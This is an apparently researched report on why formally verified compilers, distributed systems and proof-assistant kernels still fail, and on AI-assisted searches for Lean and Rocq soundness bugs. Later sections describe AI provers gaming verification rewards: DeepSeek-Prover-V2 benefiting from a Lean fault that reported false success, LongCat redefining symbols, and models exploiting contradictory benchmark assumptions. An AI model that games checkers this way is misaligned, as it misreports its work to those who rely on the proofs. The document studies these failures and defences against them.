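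Adjedj is now reworking the official kernel and has submitted several changes. Breitner reviews them and makes the same changes in con-leche, one of the kernels with a correctness proof, then repairs the proof to check that they introduce no new soundness bugs. Adjedj is also writing simpler kernels so people can more easily check whether Lean's rules are the right ones.

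## Verified compilers and systems: which parts testing found broken

The bugs described so far let a proof assistant accept a false theorem. When a theorem is about a program, people can also test the program by running it. Researchers have tested verified compilers, distributed systems and a compression library this way. A kernel bug could have let through a false correctness proof for any of them, but nearly all the faults they found were in code that no proof covered or in incomplete specifications.

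### What CompCert proves

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. A mistake in the translation can make a program misbehave even if its source code was proved correct. CompCert is a C compiler first released in 2008. Its developers, led by Xavier Leroy, wrote most of it in Coq and proved that it translates correctly. According to CompCert's news page, it qualified in March 2026 for use in a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time makers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for the compiler they used.

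Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that CompCert's guarantee has two conditions. CompCert must compile the program without reporting an error, and the program must never do anything that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If both conditions hold, the assembly code, a readable form of the processor's instructions, has the same observable behaviour as the source. For example, it makes the same calls to outside functions in the same order.

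CompCert translates the program through a series of intermediate languages, each closer to the machine than the last, and optimizes it along the way. The developers defined in Coq what programs in each language do, and proved that each translation preserves the program's behavior. Together, these proofs give the theorem about C and assembly.

Some steps in CompCert use code that has no proof. For example, it uses an OCaml program to solve the difficult problem of choosing which values to keep in the processor's few registers. A verified checker then checks the answer, much as a kernel checks a term that a tactic has built. A bug in the OCaml program can make compilation fail, but it can't make CompCert produce wrong code.

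Coq converts CompCert's definitions into OCaml code, a process called extraction, and the OCaml compiler turns that code into the executable compiler. CompCert's users therefore rely on Coq's kernel, extraction and the OCaml compiler.

### Where the proof begins and ends

A C file passes through several stages before the theorem applies, and more stages follow it.

*Stages in compiling a C file with CompCert*

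| Stage | What happens | Covered by a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing and lexing | Expands abbreviations and splits the text into words and symbols | No |
| Pre-parsing | Tells names of types from other names | No |
| Parsing | Builds a syntax tree | Yes, since 2014 |
| Elaboration | Simplifies the tree and adds types | No |
| Type checking | Checks that the types fit together | Yes, since 2015 |
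| Translation and optimisation | Turns the typed program into abstract assembly code | Yes |
| Expansion | Replaces compound operations with real instructions | No |
| Printing | Writes the instructions out as text | No |
| Assembling and linking | Other companies' or projects' tools produce the final program | No |

Elaboration in CompCert resembles elaboration in Lean, but CompCert has no kernel to catch elaboration mistakes. Its type checker confirms only that the elaborated program is well typed. If elaboration has changed what the program computes, the later stages will preserve the changed behavior.

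At the other end, the theorem stops at a data structure that describes assembly code. Some of its entries are pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", that have no single equivalent processor instruction. Unverified OCaml code expands them into real instructions and prints the result.

### Csmith's search for wrong code

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) described Csmith, a program that generates random C programs to test compilers. Such testing is difficult because the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything, and another 52 cases in which it may choose among several options. If two compilers disagree about a program that depends on any of these, neither is necessarily wrong.

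Csmith therefore builds a program piece by piece and discards any piece that its analysis cannot show to be safe. It tracks what each pointer may point to, wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow, and keeps array indexes within bounds. The finished program prints a checksum of its global variables. A separate script compiles the program with several compilers, runs each version and compares the checksums. If one compiler's version gives a different checksum from the majority, that compiler probably miscompiled the program. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output.

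"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 for GCC and 202 for LLVM, the main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

Testing also found bugs in CompCert. One test function compared −1 with the result of a logical "and", which is either 0 or 1. It should have returned 1, for "true", because −1 is smaller than both. When compiled with CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors, it returned 0. The compiled code treated the values as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into the largest number that fits in 32 bits. This bug and five others like it were in the unproved front end. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number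 types.

Two more bugs concerned the stack, the memory in which a function keeps its local variables. The PowerPC instruction that reserves stack space stores the amount in a signed 16-bit field, and CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes, which does not fit. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC did not limit the amount, because the developers expected the assembler to catch oversized values. The assembler did catch them, so these bugs stopped compilation and never produced a faulty program. Monniaux and Boulmé report that the same kind of mistake later turned up in CompCert for another processor and in CakeML, a verified compiler for a different language.

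Csmith found no other bugs in CompCert apart from a handful of crashes. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle end, where a compiler transforms and optimises the program. Csmith's designers had aimed it at that part, but they found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which is proved correct.

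This is good evidence for the proof, but only for part of C. At the time, Csmith did not generate programs that used floating-point numbers, strings, recursion, unions, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation.

### The audit of 2022

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything CompCert's guarantee depends on and traced the bugs found since Csmith. None were in the proved parts, and most were in the last stages, where CompCert expands and prints instructions.

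Some bugs were in the step that prints assembly code. CompCert printed certain fused multiply-add instructions, which multiply two numbers and add a third, with the numbers in the wrong order. The assembler accepted them because they were still valid instructions, though not the intended ones. CompCert uses these instructions only when a programmer asks for them by name, so the mistake went unnoticed for a long time.

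A more serious bug involved copying memory. CompCert expands a memory copy into code that uses a few registers as scratch space, so it has to check whether they overlap with the registers that hold the addresses. The check was wrong for four processor families, so CompCert could produce a faulty program without warning.

A scoping bug in CompCert's front end gave an array the wrong size. The program declared a new variable and, later on the same line, used its size to set the array's size. CompCert used the size of an earlier variable with the same name, so it reserved three bytes instead of four.

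The most instructive bugs were in a list that CompCert's proof relies on, which records the registers each pseudo-instruction may overwrite. The list was incomplete for three processor families, but this had not yet done any harm because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the missing registers. A developer could have added a common optimisation that kept important values there, proved it correct in Coq, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code. Every step of the proof would have been valid because the mistake was in the description of the processor, so better kernels cannot prevent this kind of failure.

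The audit also considered bugs in Coq itself. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical Coq bug a year, but think it highly unlikely that any of them affected CompCert. A developer would have had to trigger the bug by mistake without anyone noticing it in the source code, and the resulting incorrect optimisation would have had to go wrong too rarely for tests to catch. They assume that CompCert's designers would not exploit a Coq bug on purpose, which is reasonable for CompCert but would not be for a proof from an unknown source. Since February 2019, anyone has been able to recheck the whole development with coqchk.

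The audit also found no bugs caused by extraction or by the axioms that connect Coq to OCaml code. Monniaux and Boulmé remark that academics work hard to remove these possible sources of bugs, while the actual bugs call for ordinary engineering, such as testing every case of the printer. They see a "chasm" between what interests proof assistant experts and what would make verified compilers more reliable.

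### What has changed since

CompCert's developers have kept extending the proof. In November 2021, version 3.10 added bit fields to the verified part. Bit fields pack several small values into one machine word, and unproved code had previously handled them. The unproved front end still needs occasional fixes, and version 3.13 fixed some minor problems there in July 2023.

Memory copies are now moving inside the proof too, to make compiled code faster. Framatome, which builds safety systems for nuclear power plants, compiles their software with CompCert. The compiled code was slow because it copied many small records one at a time, but Framatome's engineers did not want to add complicated optimisations to code that nobody had proved correct. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how they instead rewrote the expansion of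 memory copies, with a proof, in a research version of CompCert called Chamois-CompCert. A proved step now breaks each copy into pieces that match single instructions, and only a simple one-to-one translation remains outside the proof. The affected functions ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome still had some practical and administrative work to do before it could use the new version in its products.

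CompCert's proof does not cover the assembler or linker. Berard and Kreckel mention a commercial tool, Valex, that compares the final program with CompCert's assembly code, and a research extension that also verifies the assembly step.

The test suite for CompCert-KVX, a version of CompCert for another processor, now includes random testing with the program generators Csmith and YarpGen. Randomly generated programs exposed a bug in which CompCert-KVX printed the instruction "not and" as "and", inverting the result. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) also describes combining tests with proofs while extending CompCert.

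### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers agree on the order of changes by following a protocol, which is hard to implement correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: Verdi and Chapar, which use Coq, and IronFleet, which uses Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier.

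"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, found by reading the systems' code and testing it with unreliable networks and disks. Eleven were in what the paper calls the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system.

*Bugs by system and place*

| System | Shim layer | Specification | Verification tools | Total |
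|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 16 |

Many shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. If a message arrived twice, the server applied the old update again and overwrote newer data.

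One crash did occur inside proved code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to list the requests that the first had missed. The function that built the list called itself once per entry and ran out of stack memory. Coq had generated this function from verified definitions, and the list it was computing was correct. But Coq's logic does not model running out of memory, and Verdi's theorem did not cover that kind of failure.

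The tool bugs resemble soundness bugs most closely. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file and read its messages to determine whether the proof had succeeded. If the prover crashed, the verifier reported zero errors and then reported the crash in a separate message, but the build program stopped reading after the first message. IronFleet's download included mismatched libraries that caused such a crash, and the build program then accepted any program, even one that asserted False. Neither the logic nor the prover's reasoning was at fault. The same was true in Isabelle2025-1, whose build accepted files with unfinished proofs.

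Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger products with many users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected that the right comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. The objection is fair, because the study shows that the proofs worked where they applied, but not that they were the best use of the effort.

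All 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the specifications, the tools or the shim layer, which often amount to a few hundred lines. None were in the operating system or the verifier's core, but they chose not to search those larger components for bugs and acknowledge that their results may under-represent bugs there. Comparing the three systems is more informative, because IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs.

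They also built testing tools, aimed mainly at the boundary between proved and unproved code. The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### When the specification leaves something out

A specification can be too weak to rule out the behaviour its readers most want to avoid. IronFleet's servers recognised a repeated request and carried it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew that the specification did not require the feature and disagreed that this was a bug. They had promised linearizability, a standard guarantee about the order in which operations take effect, and did not understand it to include carrying out each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

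Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake in a sample photo-sharing program. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo, but it tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) describes a function that several people have proved correct, which pads text with characters to a given length. The Lean version adds too few when the text is a Hebrew letter with vowel and accent marks, because it counts the marks as separate characters. The theorem is true if length means the number of characters the computer stores, but a user who wants to line up columns cares about the width on the screen. Proving a theorem about width would require formalising much of Unicode, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long, and perhaps the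 user's font as well.

A missing property can be hard to tell from a wrong assumption. Programmers long believed they had proved binary search correct, but their informal proofs treated integers as unlimited. On a real machine, the sum of two large positions can overflow, and the search fails. One could say that the theorem should have covered machine integers, or that the user broke its assumption. Computer Things also mentions bugs in the theorem prover itself, but calls them "so much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong".

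### lean-zip: a proved library and its runtime

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved parts of it correct. One of its main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original back.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes an attempt that April to break the verified code. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, which showed that the code was verified and might have led the AI model Claude to stop looking for bugs early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that repeatedly feed altered input to software. They ran the code 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours.

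Testing found two faults in lean-zip, one of them in the code that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP archive records the size of each file it contains, and the reader requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the archive's actual size. A tiny archive that recorded an impossibly large file size could therefore crash the program. There were no theorems about the archive reader, so nobody had specified what it should do when a recorded size was false.

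The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records to the requested size, but it did not check whether the sum fitted in 64 bits. For an enormous request, the sum wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime set aside only a small piece of memory and the program could write far past the end of it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and any Lean program that used byte arrays depended on the faulty code. A developer soon submitted a fix.

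The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The post compares this with Csmith's failure to find bugs in CompCert's proved optimisations, but the comparison overstates how well the fuzzing tested lean-zip's theorem. Csmith compared the outputs of compilers, so it could detect wrong answers. The tools Claude used look mainly for crashes and misuse of memory, and Lean's type system already prevents most memory errors in ordinary Lean code, even when nothing has been proved about it. Claude itself credited the type system. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the proof that decompression reverses compression.

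### Which part is "the program"?

Some readers of the post complained that its title suggested Lean had accepted a false proof. Lean's kernel had made no mistake, and the theorem about compression was still true. Repairing the runtime and the archive reader required no changes to the proved code or its proof. These readers added that every alternative to proof can also overlook a requirement, and has other weaknesses too.

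Others replied that people run the whole program. If an attacker uses a memory error to steal someone's money, it doesn't matter to the victim that the error was in the runtime. On this view, a vendor who advertises verified software is making a claim about everything the customer installs.

For a user deciding whether to open strangers' files with lean-zip, the second group has the better argument. The theorem covers data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker's file may have been made another way. The theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee everything users expect from a compression library. But the first group is right that the episode, unlike a kernel bug, gives no reason to doubt other theorems that Lean has checked.

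One way to satisfy both groups is to check the program that actually runs. The developers of seL4, an operating system core verified in Isabelle, chose this over CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé report that the lead designer, Gernot Heiser, could not be certain that CompCert's Coq definition of C agreed with the one in seL4's Isabelle proofs. If the definitions differed even slightly, two correct proofs would not guarantee that the compiled program was correct. The seL4 team instead compiles with GCC and verifies that the machine code matches the C source, so a bug in GCC should show up as a failed check.

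Lean's runtime is also harder to separate from its kernel than those arguing over the title implied. The runtime executes both the kernel and the compiled computations that *native_decide* accepts. Nobody appears to have used April's memory error to prove False, but August's reference-counting fault in the same runtime did allow such a proof.

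## What bug counts measure, and what AI search added to them

Counts of soundness bugs depend partly on how hard people look for them, so they don't reliably rank proof assistants. Paulson estimates that Isabelle has had about one soundness bug a decade, Monniaux and Boulmé cite one critical bug a year for Coq (now Rocq), and Breitner remembers very few in Lean before 2026. These figures put Isabelle and Lean well ahead of Rocq. But in the month from 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for seven soundness bugs in the kernel, a pace of more than 80 a year. The rate rose because people had started searching the kernel with AI, not because the kernel had got worse.

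### What goes into a rate

Paulson gave his figure from memory. It may leave out Kunčar's circular definition, which he did not regard as a soundness bug. Other failures are known only from anecdotes. According to one, the first version of Isabelle's parallel kernel, which lets work continue while a proof is pending, accepted a proof of False because a pending proof could rely on itself. Isabelle has no bug list like Rocq's, so nobody can tell whether Paulson counted this failure.

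The figure of one bug a year for Coq predates the 2024 list. That list has 56 entries over about 20 years of releases, or nearly three a year. Counting only the 45 that concern the kernels of released versions gives more than two a year.

Lean 4 has a short track record. Its first stable release was on 8 September 2023 (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*), less than three years before the bugs of July 2026. If people come across bugs at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance that they find none in t years is e^(−rt). Over 2.9 years, that chance is about 75% at Isabelle's rate of 0.1 a year and about 6% at a rate of one a year. Even finding no bugs in that period would therefore have been no reason to rank Lean above Isabelle, and only a moderate reason to rank it above Rocq.

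More users find more bugs, but only bugs that ordinary work can trigger. In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations of its editor extensions and more than 9,000 public code repositories that depend on Lean. Ordinary work could not have triggered the Collatz bug, because the elaborator rejects the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. Even a large user base will find almost none of these bugs, though one person who reads the kernel's code looking for a way in may find several.

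Even simple systems need people to read their code closely. Metamath's checkers do little more than substitute strings of symbols, and many people consider the system a toy next to Isabelle or Lean. Yet someone who studied the code of its main checkers found soundness bugs in a couple that few people had examined closely before. A small kernel is easier to inspect, but its bug count will be low even if no one has inspected it.

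### Stérin's search of March 2026

A fairer comparison would have the same searcher examine several systems for the same length of time. Tristan Stérin came close to this in March 2026. He had a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, look for proofs of False for about 72 hours, with hints from kernel developers. The agents found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean.

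If each of the seven came from a separate bug, the agents found bugs about 300 times as fast as the people who found the ones on Rocq's list. One of the seven may come from the guard-checker bug involving mutually recursive functions that Stérin and Brossard found.

Stérin acknowledged that the hints were uneven, so the result is weaker evidence for Lean's kernel over Rocq's than it appears. A good hint can narrow a search from thousands of lines of code to a single function, so a system whose developers gave better hints would look worse. The four numbers also don't cover Isabelle or HOL Light, so they don't test Paulson's claim that the smallest kernels would survive such a search best.

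Some of the bugs were also initially misjudged as harmless. This matters for every bug count in the field, because a kernel may accept an expression it should reject without anyone knowing how to use it to prove False. Whether the fault is then recorded as a soundness bug, a possible soundness bug or a cosmetic defect depends on how long someone tries to exploit it.

The search found zero for Lean, but it missed at least three ways to prove False that other people, using other models, found within five months. Brossard's advisory lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as containing the Collatz bug, so the bug was in the kernel the agents searched. Both of August's kernel bugs were also present in version 4.28.0, from early 2026.

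### The summer's finds

AI had a part in finding all seven of the kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed that summer.

*AI-assisted finds in Lean, by date of the release that fixed them (2026)*

| Release | Who found them | AI used | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin | GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | One kernel soundness bug |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar | An AI model that helped write the Collatz "disproof" | One kernel soundness bug |
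| 10 August | OpenAI | An AI-assisted search | Three kernel soundness bugs, one possible one and two faults with no known effect on soundness |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI | OpenAI's internal models | Two kernel soundness bugs and one in the runtime |
| 14 September | Trail of Bits | An AI code review tool | A function whose compiled version disagreed with its definition, and a related memory error |

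The models also showed how serious some bugs were by producing exploits for them. The seriousness of the August fault in the kernel's stored equalities may not be obvious, but according to the Lean Language Reference, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from it. For the other August kernel bug, OpenAI's models generated a further exploit after the first repair, and Lean's developers added it to their tests. Without an exploit, developers have to judge a fault by reading the code, and the March experiment had already shown that such judgements can be wrong.

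Selsam reported these bugs to the Lean FRO, which fixed them and published the details, and this raised Lean's bug count. If a company had found the same bugs and kept them to itself, the count would be lower even though the kernel would be less safe.

### A finite stock or a steady supply

De Moura expected more bugs. Brossard quotes his explanation from the time of the Collatz repair: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Within four weeks, the developers had released fixes for five more soundness bugs. No further soundness bug in Lean's kernel seems to have become public since 21 August, and by December Breitner was describing the bugs as a "short spike".

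The number of bugs found may have fallen because AI had nearly exhausted a finite stock or because less searching was done. Lean's release notes do not give the hours or computing power that OpenAI's models spent on the kernel, or indicate whether the search continued into the autumn.

Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of the total number of bugs. If one finds a bugs, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the total is about ab/c. For example, lists of six and five bugs with three in common would give a total of ten. Lean's developers fix bugs so quickly that a later search of the official kernel cannot find them again. The closest case to a repeat find was in nanoda, where Jeremy Chen reported the same fault that Kumar's proof exploited. That overlap would suggest a small total, but Kumar cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

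The stock of bugs that can be found also depends on who is searching. Searches in July and August found the three bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 missed in March, and stronger models may find some that current searches miss. Developers also keep adding code, which can introduce new bugs. Rocq's bug in mutually recursive functions entered the guard checker with version 8.20 in 2024, some three decades after the guard checker was introduced. Repairs can also remove bugs that nobody has found. The Lean Language Reference lists a change of 21 August that makes the kernel recheck its own induction rules, which should prevent a whole family of possible mistakes.

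Most likely, AI models became good enough in 2026 to work through a backlog of bugs that had built up over many years, and cleared most of the bugs they could find in Lean. Three quiet months are only weak evidence for this, because Lean's recent record had looked just as quiet in June 2026.

Rocq's backlog has taken longer to clear. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), with data from 21 November, lists the fix for one guard-checker bug as proposed but not yet merged, three months after the bug received its CVE number. Code that exploits the bug is public. Such listings can lag behind the project, as the advisory on Rocq's universe check did, so the fix may already have been merged.

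### How a reward can teach a model to use a defect

In all these searches, somebody asked for a proof of False or for bugs. A model that exploited a checker when asked for an honest proof would be more worrying. Reinforcement learning could produce this behavior without anyone intending it.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training setup for a model that writes Lean proofs. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compared each proof with the other 31 for the same problem and made the model more likely to write proofs like the successful ones.

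In the standard form of this method, the program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction p of the proofs succeed, each success gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p). When 31 of 32 proofs succeed, the weight is about 0.18. When only one succeeds, it is about 5.6, or 31 times as much. This weighting is reasonable for valid proofs, since a rare success on a hard problem is worth learning from. But a trick that gets a bad proof accepted also produces a lone success on a problem where every valid approach fails, and the method rewards it just as strongly.

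The trick only has to turn up once for this to start. Each round produces 8,192 proofs. If the model writes an exploitable phrase by chance in one proof out of 10,000, the phrase has a better than 90% chance of appearing within three rounds. An exploit that appears by chance once in a trillion proofs would almost certainly not appear even in a thousand rounds. Models trained this way would therefore probably pick up easy tricks in the software around the kernel long before they stumbled on anything like the Collatz bug, which needed a metaprogram and a deliberately constructed hash collision.

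Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's developers repeatedly collected the proofs that Lean had accepted and trained the next version of the model to imitate them. Any bad proof that passed would have been among those examples, so this stage could also have spread a trick further.

### What DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025. The larger of its two versions proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and 49 of the 658 problems in the harder PutnamBench.

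The next day, a reader noticed something odd about the two example proofs in the paper's appendix, both of which relied on *apply?*. This command searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. If it finds none, it lists suggestions and leaves a gap, as *sorry* does. The proofs contained almost nothing else of substance. Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) preserves the discussion that followed on the Lean users' forum, where another user reported that a different checking program, the Kimina Lean Server, marked the first proof as incomplete.

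Lean normally warns when a proof has a gap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that in versions before 4.20.0, a gap combined with a mismatch in universe levels could make Lean report success without that warning, even though no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. They found this fault in at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs, one from miniF2F and two that the small model wrote for PutnamBench.

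The mismatch needed a universe level that the theorem's statement did not mention. The small model's PutnamBench proofs supplied one by converting ordinary numbers into cardinals, which measure the sizes of possibly infinite sets, and back. The paper presented this as an achievement. *deepseek prover v2 overview*, a summary of the paper, lists under "Skill Discovery" 13 PutnamBench problems that the small model solved and the large one missed, and attributes the small model's success to commands for handling cardinals. Rute pointed out that converting to cardinals and back could trigger the bug, and found it suspicious that the small model did this often. Nobody in these exchanges established that all 13 proofs were bad.

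Rute at first called this a soundness bug in Lean that an AI had found and exploited. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to the kernel, and that the main failure was an AI pipeline that never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the proof. Another user's test supports Massot. In a pre-release of Lean 4.19.0, the user "proved" False with an ordinary *sorry* and a stray universe level, and the audit command listed no axioms. But when the user tried to derive 1 + 1 = 3 from the result, the kernel returned an error because it had no record of the theorem. Rute withdrew the stronger wording and apologised for being "too sensationalist".

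It is harder to tell whether the model had learned the trick. Rute was surprised that it did not use *apply?* everywhere, since the command seemed able to close any goal. One user replied that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for it to settle on the trick. Another thought the model had hit the bug by accident in the bad miniF2F proof. That proof was the only one in the published miniF2F solutions that used the command, and it changed the score by 0.4 percentage points on the half of the benchmark that DeepSeek had also used for training.

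The use of cardinals is better evidence of learning. It adds nothing to an argument about whole numbers, so it would be unlikely to become common unless something rewarded it. Lean's false report of success would have done so. But nobody outside DeepSeek has seen how often the pattern appeared at each stage of training, which would show whether the reward made it spread.

### Cases outside the kernel

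*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which covers a different prover, gives stronger evidence that reinforcement learning spreads such tricks. It describes "severe reward hacking" during training. The reward program checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem's text had not changed, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. The model could, for example, add a helper definition that gave a familiar symbol a new meaning, so that the same text expressed something trivial.

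The developers responded with a program that takes apart each proof to look for such components. They then tested two models on 1,024 training problems, one trained with the old reward and the other trained for about as long with the new one. The first had become good at writing proofs that cheated but passed the old checks, while the second produced a higher share of valid proofs. The models differed mainly in what earned a reward, so this is close to a controlled experiment. Every false proof was a failure of the reward program, because Lean's kernel had correctly checked the theorem in its altered meaning.

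A model can also exploit a mistake in the problem itself. In an exchange with Rute, a Lean user reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved an incorrectly formalized miniF2F problem by deriving a contradiction from its assumptions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks and their variants, and confirmed 398 defects by machine, including assumptions that contradict each other. In one problem, a number N had to be the smallest period of a sequence, but the formal version required that no smaller number be a period, including 0, which is a period of every sequence. Training problems with contradictory assumptions give a model many chances to learn to look for a contradiction before it attempts the mathematics, because it is rewarded each time it finds one.

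Something similar happened before large language models dominated the field. Rute, who helped develop Graph2Tac, an AI prover for Coq, recalled that it came across an axiom amounting to False that its developers had not thought to check for.

### Has an AI exploited a kernel unasked?

In December 2026, Breitner remarked that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unasked. If "Lean" means the kernel, none of the cases contradicts him. If it means the whole program, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 comes close to a counterexample, because it benefited from a real defect in Lean without being asked to. He could fairly answer that the model was not an agent trying to exploit anything, and that training had merely favoured a pattern that happened to pass.

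Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim much more than this evidence supports when they write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". DeepSeek's large model had access to the same loophole and apparently made little use of it. They recommend using repaired versions of Lean, checking the axioms and making the reward as strict as the strictest available check, and this advice doesn't depend on provers exploiting every loophole.

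The argument that a kernel exploit is too improbable to arise during training has also weakened. It depends on the model writing proofs more or less blindly, but current models can read the kernel's source code, guess that a check is missing and test the guess. The bugs found in 2026 show that some models succeed at this when asked. Only a lack of inclination or opportunity now keeps a model from doing it unasked, and training that rewards accepted proofs can create the inclination.

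Some outsiders have wondered whether OpenAI's models found all of their Lean bugs when asked to look for them, or found a few while cheating during training. The Lean Language Reference attributes the three August bugs to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search. It does not describe how the earlier bugs were found.

Breitner reviews changes to Lean's kernel, so he is likely to hear of any public case, but he cannot inspect companies' training runs. Any company that kept the proofs Lean accepted during training before July 2026 could recheck them on a repaired kernel. A proof that passes on the old kernel and fails on the repaired one might be the kind of case Breitner has not seen, or it might only have hit a stricter memory or recursion limit. No company seems to have published such a test.

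## Whether a second checker fails independently of the first

A second checker is useful only if it rejects bad proofs that the first one accepts. It might accept them too if the proof's author has tampered with it or if both checkers have the same bug. Lean's developers guard against tampering by converting each proof to plain text before they recheck it, but there is no equally simple remedy for shared bugs.

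### How Comparator rechecks a proof

Lean's *Comparator*, the manual for the tool of that name, describes an arrangement with two files. The person who wants a proof writes a Challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The untrusted author writes a Solution file, which repeats the statement and proves it. Comparator then takes these steps:

1. It compiles Challenge in a sandbox, where code can read the computer's files but can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device folder.
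2. It runs a program called lean4export in a stricter sandbox. This program turns the compiled result into text that lists every definition, theorem and proof term in Lean's core language.
3. It compiles and exports Solution in the same way.
4. It confirms that every definition on which the theorem's statement depends is identical in the two exports.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
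6. It passes Solution's declarations to Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, to nanoda.

Step 4 stops a trick that no kernel can detect. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a file that makes the plus sign mean multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid, because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean compiles the file, and lean4checker, a program that rechecks compiled files with Lean's kernel, also accepts it. Comparator would reject it, because the plus sign in the Challenge file still means addition.

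The comparison can't help when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose someone asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping that the solver will answer "true" or "false" and prove the equivalence. The solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to the manual, another verifier, perhaps a human, must always look at such solutions.

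Users also have to avoid compiling the Solution file before they run Comparator, because code in that file could change the Challenge file to state an easier theorem. The sandbox has had faults too, and the recommended command includes an extra restriction to guard against a known one.

A hostile Solution file might still take control of lean4export while being read, but the attacker would gain little. Inside the sandbox, a hijacked exporter can only write different text, and the kernels check whatever text they receive.

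### A number that existed only in memory

Lean saves compiled work in olean files, which store its data as it was laid out in memory. These files load quickly because Lean maps them straight back into memory and follows their pointers without validating them. Loading an untrusted olean file therefore lets its author place arbitrary data in the checker's memory.

In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a malformed number. The number did not have the memory layout that the kernel's built-in arithmetic requires, so the kernel confirmed two contradictory statements about it.

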